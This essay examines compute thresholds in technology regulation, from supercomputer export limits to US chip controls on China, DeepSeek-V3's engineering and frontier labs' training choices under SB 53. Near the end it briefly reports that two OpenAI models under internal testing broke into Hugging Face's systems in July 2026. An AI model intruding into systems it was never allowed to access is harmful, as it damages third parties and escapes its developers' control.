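In 1996 the US government let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. Two years later a purpose-built machine broke a 56-bit key in under three days, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of the limits. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites and browsers still accepted the weak export-grade keys, so an attacker could force a connection to use one. The victims included Americans, even though the rule had never barred them from using strong encryption.

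### Supercomputers and the speed formula

Export controls on fast computers are the closest precedent for a FLOP threshold. The United States and its allies restricted sales to communist countries, and later to countries that might use the machines to design nuclear weapons. Officials decided which computers needed a licence by calculating a speed from each machine's specifications, whereas a training threshold is set in total operations.

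The formula became outdated more than once. Lawrence reported in 1988, in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, that varied new designs made the measure then in use hard to apply consistently. The measure that replaced it counted millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) trace its limits up to 2002 in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. From 1996, the table gives the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

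| Year | Speed above which exports needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| Early 2000 | 6,500 and 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new formula) |
| 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, but officials were still following the market. In August 2000 they expected computers with eight ordinary processors and a speed of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 MTOPS or more, at least three times the 1996 limit for military buyers.

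Raising the number couldn't deal with clusters, which link many ordinary computers to work on one problem. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, from readily available parts. The rule applied to individual machines, so a buyer could import the parts without a licence. GAO called the system ineffective. A buyer could also get round the limit with a single machine by importing a computer with room for four processors but only one installed, then adding three more later.

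Clusters weren't perfect substitutes. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that running one was harder than building it. Without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and manage the flow of data by hand.

The controls mostly did not cause the work on clusters. American military researchers were combining computers in the 1960s, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, and clustering later spread because it made computing much cheaper. The controls also can't explain a cluster pictured in GAO's report at Clemson University in South Carolina, because Clemson needed no export licence to buy an American supercomputer.

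India is a partial exception. In the mid-1980s it tried to buy an American Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting. The United States refused the sale, according to *Supercomputing in India* by C-DAC, the agency India set up in 1988 to build its own machines. C-DAC was given about $12 million for three years. *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, by the computer scientist Patnaik, cites delays in getting the Cray as a major motivation for the project, along with a belief that India had the talent to do without it.

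C-DAC delivered PARAM, which linked 256 processors, in 1991. Its theoretical peak was a billion operations a second, though real programs ran at 100 to 200 million. The processors were British and therefore outside the American embargo, as Geospatial World notes. India later sold PARAM machines abroad, including to two research institutes in Russia.

This is the closest the computer case comes to research redirection. A refusal or delay led India's government to found an institution that was still building supercomputers decades later. The embargo helps to explain why India built a supercomputer at all, but the choice of technique owed more to the state of the technology. Patnaik writes that linking many processors seemed to be the only way to build the next generation of supercomputers, and teams in Europe were building similar machines.

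Experts had warned about the formula early on. A study that the American government commissioned from Stanford University concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls. Officials replaced it eleven years later, after agreeing on a new formula with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the change. For each computer:

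weighted teraflops = trillions of 64-bit operations per second × weight

The weight is 0.9 for vector computers, expensive machines built to apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. A vector computer therefore reached the new limit of 0.75 at 0.83 trillion operations a second, while a computer built from ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. Officials wanted to control purpose-built supercomputers without restricting clusters of cheap parts, which they could no longer keep from anyone.

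The old formula also counted operations on shorter numbers. Cheap chips had become good at these operations in order to handle sound and video, and counting them could double a computer's apparent scientific power. The new formula left them out, which made sense for measuring how well a computer could simulate nuclear weapons. But modern AI training relies heavily on short numbers, so the new formula doesn't count much of what AI chips can do, and the chip controls that began in 2022 use a different measure.

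GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) also examined 29 computers that had needed export licences since 2002 and found that 28 would not need them under the new limit. Officials had based the limit partly on the clusters that China already had, but GAO couldn't reconstruct how they had arrived at 0.75. The Defense Department replied that computing changed too fast for anyone to do the analysis of every possible military use that the law required.

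The limit then began rising again. In December 2009 the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise it, but the president's report on the increase didn't reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the limit from 29 to 70, a level officials expected to last a few years. Between 2006 and 2023 the limit doubled about every two and a half years.

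### Why some limits held

In all four cases the rule was based on an ingredient of military power, such as a ship's weight or a missile's silo, and engineers had another way to get the same result. Governments also readily changed the number in a rule but were slow to change what they counted. American officials raised the MTOPS limit seven times between 1993 and 2002 without changing the formula. A higher limit pleases exporters and is easy to write down, but a new formula requires agreement on what the rule is for. California's yearly review of its AI thresholds could likewise change the numbers but not what they measure.

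These cases overstate how often limits fail, because people write about the failures. The same agreements also contained limits that worked. The Washington treaty required navies to scrap battleships. Time's *18th Mensiversary* reported that the United States disposed of two dozen completed or partly built warships within the allotted 18 months, receiving $2.3 million in scrap for ships that had cost $197 million. The main naval powers then built very few battleships until the late 1930s. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and its limits were still in force in late 2001, according to the National Security Archive. The United States withdrew the following year.

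A limit can hold for years and still redirect a good deal of research. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, but aircraft carriers were a potential substitute. A U.S. Navy history points out that the treaty encouraged navies to convert unfinished hulls into carriers instead of scrapping them, though it also capped total carrier tonnage. The historian John Kuehn argues that the treaty's constraints partly explain the American navy's innovations between the wars, and Pearlman (2010), in *Agents of Innovation*, agrees that the treaty left that navy stronger by 1941.

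The ABM Treaty did more to cover substitutes. Besides limiting the number of interceptors, it banned the development of defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A country therefore couldn't get more protection by moving the same technology to a place the treaty didn't mention.

The rival explanation applies to these successes too. Governments were short of money after the First World War and may have built fewer battleships anyway. The United States shut down its only missile defence site in 1976, although the treaty allowed it to stay open, which suggests the country didn't much want the missile defences it had given up. Computer controls were also easier to enforce when American companies made nearly all the world's few supercomputers, and the controls weakened as ordinary processors caught up.

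## Chip export controls and the research of Chinese labs

Since October 2022, the United States has used numerical thresholds for chip performance to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese labs have had to work with slower or fewer chips, while American labs could buy as many as they could afford. This is the closest thing in AI to a natural experiment, since the rule restricts one group of labs but not a similar group. DeepSeek, the best-documented case, did some engineering because of the rule, but most of the efficiency work that made it famous would have been worth doing at any lab. The evidence that the controls delay Chinese models is more direct, but it is recent and comes mostly from unnamed sources.

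### Two numbers on a chip

Training a large model takes thousands of chips, which spend part of their time on arithmetic and part on exchanging results. The rule published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) tested both abilities. A chip needed a licence for export to China, which officials would normally refuse, if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and also had a processing score of at least 4,800:

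score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for AI, barely met both tests, with a score just under 5,000 and links that carried exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

A chip needed a licence only if it met the tests for both computing speed and link speed, so Nvidia kept its chips' computing speed and slowed their links to avoid the rule. The company had about $400 million a quarter in Chinese sales at stake, according to Fortune (2023). Its A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, and a spokesperson quoted by Euronews (2022) said nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Within about a month of the rule, at least two Chinese server makers were offering the A800. The H800 was a similar version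 of the newer H100, with link speed cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400.

This was threshold gaming by a supplier, and officials soon concluded that it had worked. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the agency dropped the link-speed test that Nvidia had designed around, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A chip with a score of 4,800 now needed a licence whatever its link speed. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials said the new tests covered both the A800 and the H800.

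To stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, the agency also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a density of 5.92 or more now needs a licence if it scores 1,600 or more, and a lighter procedure covers a band of chips below that. The density test gives designers a reason to make chips larger. A chip that scores 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. If a designer spread the same performance over 700 square millimetres, the density would fall to 2.9 and the chip would escape both the licence and the lighter procedure. The extra silicon is expensive, but the incentive is much like the one that led Japanese carmakers to add weight to their cars.

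This time officials changed what they counted within about a year, whereas they took eleven years to change the supercomputer formula. But Chinese labs kept the H800s they had already bought, and they could still rent controlled chips from data centres abroad.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and published the details in December 2024, more than a year after the United States had restricted exports of the H800 to China. V3 is a mixture of experts, which means that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks and the model uses only a few of them for each token. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time.

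The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), including 2.664 million for pre-training. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. This figure covers only the final training run and excludes the cost of earlier research and trial runs.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The European Commission's rule of thumb, counting only the active parameters, gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's own estimate of 250 billion operations per token gives 3.7 × 10^24. Both figures are roughly a third of Europe's threshold and 3% to 4% of the American states' threshold.

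Those thresholds had nothing to do with how much compute V3's training used. Pre-training took about 54 days, so the same cluster would have needed about five and a half months to reach 10^25 FLOP and four and a half years to reach 10^26. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's engineers, describes a network design that could connect up to 16,384 chips. The engineers deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". They don't name the constraints, but the ban on further H800 sales is the obvious candidate. With all 16,384 chips running as efficiently as the smaller cluster, the network could have reached 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks.

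**Low-precision training.** Labs usually train with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and saves memory. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range. If one value in a large group is unusually big, the software must scale the whole group down to fit it, and the small values lose precision. DeepSeek gave every small block of values its own scaling factor, so an outlier reduces the precision of only its own block.

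A second problem was that the chip keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In one test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision throughout. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

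An 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one toward a chip's export score, so a lab that learns to train with 8 bits gets twice as many useful operations from a chip with the same score. Research on 8-bit training would not help a lab stay under a training-compute threshold, because the rule of thumb for estimating training compute ignores precision.

**Compressed attention memory.** When a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a long conversation, these results can fill much of a chip's memory. V3 compresses each token's results into a short list of numbers and expands them when needed. It stores 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up 7 gigabytes with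 V3, compared with 33 and 52 with the other two models.

An H800 exchanges data about four times faster with the seven other chips in its server than with chips in other servers. V3's experts are on different chips, so each token's data has to travel to the experts that will process it. Without special communication code, V3's chips would have spent about as long communicating as computing.

DeepSeek dealt with this in several ways:

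- Each token uses eight specialised experts, which could be on eight different servers. DeepSeek restricted them to four servers at most. The data crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster internal links then pass it on.
- A schedule called DualPipe has each chip compute on one batch of data while it sends another.
- Custom code reserves 20 of the chip's 132 processing units for moving data, which leaves about 15% fewer for arithmetic.
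- DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits the arithmetic of a single layer among several chips, because it needs very fast links.

### Separating the rule from ordinary thrift

Zhao and colleagues present DeepSeek's communication work as a response to the H800's limits, but the details only partly support this. The export rule slowed the links inside a server, while limiting each token to four servers reduces traffic between servers, which the rule did not restrict. An unrestricted H100 has internal links more than twice as fast, so the network between servers would be even slower relative to them. DeepSeek tuned the design to the H800's ratio of internal to between-server speed, but a lab with H100s would have had good reason to do something similar.

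Zhao and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's decision to give up tensor parallelism directly to the reduced link speed. That decision led to further work, because DeepSeek then had to save a lot of memory elsewhere.

| Work | What it saved | Connection to the export rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training without tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Direct; DeepSeek blames the slower links |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Tuned to the H800, but useful on any similar cluster |
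| DualPipe and custom communication code | Time spent waiting for data | Partial; DualPipe also helps where communication is light |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic, memory and traffic | Indirect; scarce chips do more |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory while answering | Weak; H800s kept 80 gigabytes of memory |
| Mixture of experts | About nine-tenths of the arithmetic per token, compared with Llama 3.1 405B | Weak; older than the controls |

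Other labs were also working on most of the techniques in the lower half of the table. Google researchers had published large mixture-of-experts models before 2022. Qwen and Llama already used a different method of shrinking attention memory, and Nvidia's own software supported 8-bit training before V3, although Zhao and colleagues say that no large open model had used it. Choosing a mixture of experts made the slow links a bigger problem for DeepSeek, because experts on different chips generate a lot of traffic between them. If slow links had been its main concern, DeepSeek would probably have chosen another design. It seems to have cared more about saving arithmetic, as any lab with a limited budget would.

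A chip shortage also makes every method of saving compute more valuable, including methods unrelated to the links between chips. The controls do have this effect, but it is almost impossible to separate from the effect of a shortage of money. DeepSeek was also competing with companies that had tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and Zhao and colleagues describe V3 as continuing the lab's earlier work on low-cost computing.

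Adapting models to Chinese chips is a clearer case of redirection. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examines how to run DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system. An American lab that can buy Nvidia's best chips has little reason to study that. But the controls aren't the only cause, because Huawei wants to sell computers and would have needed software for them anyway.

### Looking for a change of topic

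*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes DeepSeek's models as an adjustment to the controls, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware limits forced Chinese developers towards efficiency. Both point out that DeepSeek used H800s. That doesn't show what the lab would have studied if it had owned H100s, and one model can't establish a trend across a country's labs.

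*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. The study is weak evidence about AI labs because it covers only chip companies, and governments were subsidising chip research at the same time.

A better test would be to sort papers by topic and compare the two countries before and after October 2022. Suppose 4% of AI papers in each country had dealt with communication between chips, and the share then rose to 10% in China and 8% in the United States. The American share would have risen four points without any shortage caused by the controls, so the controls could plausibly explain only the other two points of China's six-point rise.

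Even that estimate could be too low or too high. American labs read DeepSeek's papers, and if they copied its methods, the gap between the countries would understate the effect of the controls. Differences in secrecy would make the gap overstate it. DeepSeek has released its communication code and its 8-bit arithmetic code, while the leading American labs keep much of their training engineering private, so Chinese labs could appear more interested in efficiency simply because they publish more of their work on it.

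Paper counts also don't show whether the controls changed which problems Chinese labs study, because they measure only how much researchers publish and how often others cite it. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) reports that China produces about 38% of AI publications and 48% of the most cited ones. Matching research topics to each lab's chip supply would be even harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that its data cover only 10% to 20% of China's AI computing performance, and suggests that the controls may have made supercomputer owners more secretive.

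### A limit with no exemption for small models

Under chip controls, a Chinese lab doesn't gain the right to buy H100s by training a smaller model. The controls therefore give it no legal reason to stop at any particular size, as a training threshold would, so DeepSeek-V3's position below 10^25 FLOP is not an example of bunching.

The controls also restrict inference, because labs use the same chips for training and for answering questions. A training threshold makes inference relatively attractive, but a shortage of chips makes both more expensive. Inference also depends on fast links between chips. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the network between their servers would cap V3's output at about 67 tokens a second for each user. On a newer Nvidia system, in which 72 chips share fast links, the cap would be about 1,200. Both numbers are theoretical, but they suggest that a lab under chip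 controls would struggle to make up for less training with longer reasoning.

DeepSeek built a reasoning model within months of OpenAI, which had no trouble buying chips. Export controls are therefore not needed to explain the interest in reasoning models.

The Chinese case can test Hicks's idea that inventors find ways to use less of an input when it becomes scarce, and V3 gives that idea modest support. This is relevant to a hard cap on training compute, but much less relevant to the present laws in California and Europe, which don't make compute scarce. The case offers no evidence about safety research, since the controls don't require anyone to run evaluations or write risk plans.

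### Fewer chips, later models

Renting chips was the largest gap left in the controls in 2023. Greenberg Traurig notes that a Chinese company needed a licence even to buy controlled chips for a subsidiary abroad, but it could rent time on chips someone else owned. In November 2026 the United States moved to close this gap too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence for advanced chips they use to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule took effect on November 19 and also extended licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

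Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot rents its computing power, mostly from providers overseas. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The Business Times carried the Reuters report in November 2026, and Faisal (2026) summarises it in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but one source said the new restrictions could push the launch into 2027.

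These are forecasts, and the companies' sources may have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. The same report also attributes the delay to American efforts to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models, so chips may account for only part of it. Still, Moonshot's plans before the rule suggest delay rather than a new research direction. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that the next Kimi model would be much larger than the last. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) reported that the company was looking for Nvidia chips in Europe in early November. Four years after the first controls, Moonshot was still trying to get more computing power, regardless of any efforts to use less.

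The controls may also have been less strict in practice than on paper. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reported an American official's accusation that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) later covered a Bloomberg report that the company had agreed to rent 32 servers in China containing banned chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. Official policy has also both tightened and loosened. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licensing some chip sales to China, including a cap of half the volume that the seller ships to American customers. If Chinese labs could get restricted chips, comparing them with American labs would understate how a fully enforced limit changes research.

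The November rule allows a better comparison because it affects some Chinese labs much more than others. Moonshot relied on rented chips abroad, whereas DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. If labs that had rented abroad shift towards compute-saving research during 2027, and labs with their own chips don't, differences between China and the United States can't explain the shift. Labs that own chips may still be richer or have different customers, so researchers would need to compare each group's research before and after the rule.

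## What frontier labs have done under training-compute laws

Since late 2024, much of American labs' progress has come from reasoning and better algorithms rather than ever larger training runs. A training-compute law would encourage this shift, but the labs also had strong commercial reasons for it, and the laws placed few burdens on them. The evidence mostly favours the commercial explanation, although outsiders know too little about individual training runs to rule out that labs deliberately stayed below the legal thresholds.

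### Better models from less training

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, compares models by their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article, compares these losses with Anthropic's internal score for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI greatly expanded pre-training, had a lower loss than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

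Reasoning training improved on GPT-4o's score by 15.5 points, while a much larger pre-training run improved on it by 10. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Longer answers account for part of the 15.5-point gain.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which it had released about five months earlier. Epoch's researchers thought OpenAI had found it more worthwhile to expand post-training on a smaller model, and they expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6. OpenAI hasn't published a training-compute figure for either GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

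On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. These include models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude takes. The disclosure was surprising because in October 2025, just after California passed SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had expected more major labs to cross 10^26 FLOP soon. It reported outside estimates that only a few models had done so, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI.

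The figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic also said that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the size of frontier models, had guessed that Anthropic used 3 × 10^26 for its Opus 4 series. Nesov now thinks several Opus models fell below 10^26, but says Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above it.

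### The commercial explanation

Labs were training smaller models even though they could afford to train larger ones. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026. At the rental price and efficiency that DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $150 million, which is what Anthropic spent on compute every day and a half.

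This looks odd at first because, in the cost model described earlier, a lab should spend similar amounts on training and inference, and a lab with many customers should spend more on training. Anthropic could have afforded to train every model it released with far more than 10^26 operations.

A final training run uses only some of a lab's research compute, since experiments, abandoned runs and data generation also need it. Labs release new models every few months, so they can't let each run continue for a year.

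The cost of serving customers also limits model size. By the European Commission's rule of thumb, a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 11 times as much training data as DeepSeek used for V3 to reach 10^26 FLOP. A lab that wants a model of that size because it is cheap to run will normally stay well below the threshold. Reinforcement learning adds compute, but it would have to add a great deal to reach 10^26 FLOP.

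McCandlish credits algorithms for many of the recent gains. A lab that learns to get the same performance from a third of the compute can either train a better model or save the other two-thirds, which a lab with many customers can put to good use. McCandlish also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although Anthropic can't see their figures.

It's less clear how long reasoning training will keep needing so little compute. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the compute labs used for it was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) argues that this newer kind of training reduces the information a model can learn per hour by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. A little reinforcement learning can still teach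 a strong model to use what it already knows, but further gains may need far more compute. If so, labs' total training compute should start to rise again, as Epoch expected for GPT-6.

Labs had little reason to avoid the American laws. SB 53 became less demanding as it went through the legislature. The California State Assembly's analysis lists changes made in response to opponents, including dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. The law applies to only "a handful of actors", according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*.

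A company also gains less from keeping one model under the 10^26 threshold than it would in the notch model. McCandlish referred only to "most" Claude models, which implies that at least one exceeded the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer in California, so it needs a risk framework anyway. For each further model it keeps below the threshold, it avoids a transparency report and some incident-reporting duties, which would cost it far less than losing customers to a better model.

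Staying under 10^26 doesn't help with European law either. McCandlish expects a 10^25 threshold to cover more Claude models, so at least some must fall between 10^25 and 10^26. Anthropic would be avoiding California's reports while still accepting the evaluations and much larger fines that come with selling those models in Europe.

Anthropic has also asked for a lower compute threshold. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most other companies. A lab that had arranged its research to stay under 10^26 would lose the benefit of doing so if legislators adopted the lower threshold.

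That evidence is good but not conclusive, because asking for a law costs a company less than obeying it. European rules also already require Anthropic to do much of what a lower American threshold would require, so the extra cost to it may be small. Puller's model of environmental standards shows why a company might want a rule that costs it less to follow than it costs its rivals.

### Reasons to suspect gaming anyway

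Training compute has become harder to check. OpenAI published the figure for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld it for GPT-4 in March 2023, and leading labs now usually keep such figures secret. This secrecy makes gaming easier to hide, but it can't have begun as a response to compute laws, because GPT-4 came out seven months before the American executive order that set the first federal reporting threshold.

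Labs also have a good commercial reason for secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish likewise said that publishing the compute figures had competitive downsides. But a lab that was gaming a threshold could give the same explanation just as plausibly.

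The counting rules leave room for choices that an outsider would never see. Epoch points out that the usual way of adding up compute leaves out the separate reward models that labs train to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Moonshot used models to produce whole practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and grading criteria. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, though phi-4 is an extreme case. A lab whose total is close to a threshold could move work into one of these categories, or leave it there.

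Splitting a training run between data centres is another form of evasion. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that it would let a developer avoid rules that make each data centre identify its largest customers. It wouldn't lower the model's total training compute, which is what SB 53 and the European law count, but it would make that total easier to conceal. According to the essay, leading American companies probably wouldn't do this. The essay also says that nearly every lab wants to combine distant data centres for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of electricity in any one place. Wider use of the technique therefore wouldn't show that anyone was avoiding a law.

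Labs may be planning for stricter laws than today's. In November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations for mandatory standards, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A lab choosing the size of a 2027 model has to consider which laws will apply when the model is finished, and an exemption could matter much more then.

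This concern is reasonable. The recommendations would raise the stakes, but they would also weaken the incentive to stay under a compute line, because they include baseline standards for all AI developers. If a legislature adopted that recommendation literally, a developer could not avoid the standards by doing a smaller training run.

According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan, whose own company would face limits on training compute, warns that if a limit covered only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. His prediction concerns a cap that excludes reinforcement learning, but current laws count it, so a lab can't use more reinforcement learning to get under their thresholds unless it cuts pre-training by more than it adds.

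### Telling the explanations apart

None of this evidence formally tests whether the laws changed what labs do. Four kinds of test are possible, and public information is already enough for rough versions of three.

The first compares the dates of changes in research with the dates of laws.

| Date | Rules | Models and research |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | No compute threshold yet | OpenAI publishes work on rewarding each correct step in a mathematical solution |
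| October 2023 | US executive order sets a reporting line at 10^26 | |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an earlier bill | OpenAI releases a preview of o1 |
| January 2025 | US executive order revoked | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| August 2025 | European duties begin above 10^25 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| December 2026 | | Anthropic reveals that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 |

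The executive order is the most useful entry because it was revoked. From January 2025 until SB 53 took effect a year later, no American law imposed duties at 10^26. If that threshold had been pushing labs towards reasoning, they should have eased off once it was gone. Instead, Epoch observed reasoning training growing far faster than pre-training during 2025. Labs may have expected another law, since SB 53 was before the legislature for much of that year, but OpenAI was already working on step-by-step reasoning before anyone had a compute threshold to anticipate.

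The second test is whether models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26 in training compute. Epoch AI's data on models would be the natural place to check, but the estimates are rough. Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 series appears to have been at least three times too high for some models. If several labs had all stopped at 9.5 × 10^25 and outsiders' estimates were typically wrong by a factor of three, the estimates would range from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and the cluster would disappear. One source of error is that someone who knows how many chips a lab used still has to guess whether it trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which can change the estimate by a factor of two or more.

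McCandlish's statement is more informative than those estimates because it comes from the company. A lab that wanted the best model it could get without crossing 10^26 would use nearly all of the allowed compute, but Anthropic often used considerably less. This is evidence against gaming, unless the company keeps a very wide safety margin, as American cruiser designers did in the 1920s. Exact compute figures for each model would settle the question, but Anthropic hasn't published them.

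A third test compares labs that a law affects with labs that it doesn't. DeepSeek had too few chips to approach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, yet it began developing reasoning models almost as soon as OpenAI did. Among labs under the same law, OpenAI and xAI apparently exceeded the threshold in 2025, while Anthropic mostly stayed below it in 2026. Both comparisons suggest that technical opportunity and each company's efficiency matter more than the law. They are crude, though, since DeepSeek was short of chips and the American figures come from different years.

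Internal documents would be the best evidence, especially a budget showing that managers moved a team from pre-training to reasoning because of a compliance estimate. Regulators could ask for such records, an evaluator with staff inside a lab might see them, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations. But staying under the compute threshold is legal, so an employee who saw a lab do it might have no violation to report.

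A drop in training compute during late 2026 could also come from voluntary restraint. According to Nesov, Anthropic has delayed a large pre-training run until January 2027 as a voluntary step to slow frontier AI development. In the data, a lab that holds back over safety concerns would look much like one avoiding a law.

### Why SB 53 missed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

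McCandlish attributes this to the compute threshold, saying that relying on 10^26 alone left the incident outside the law. This is plausible, because an amendment to an earlier version of SB 53 removed models below the threshold, so a model under 10^26 can fall outside the law even when its developer has others above it. But the incident involved OpenAI, and McCandlish also says that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures.

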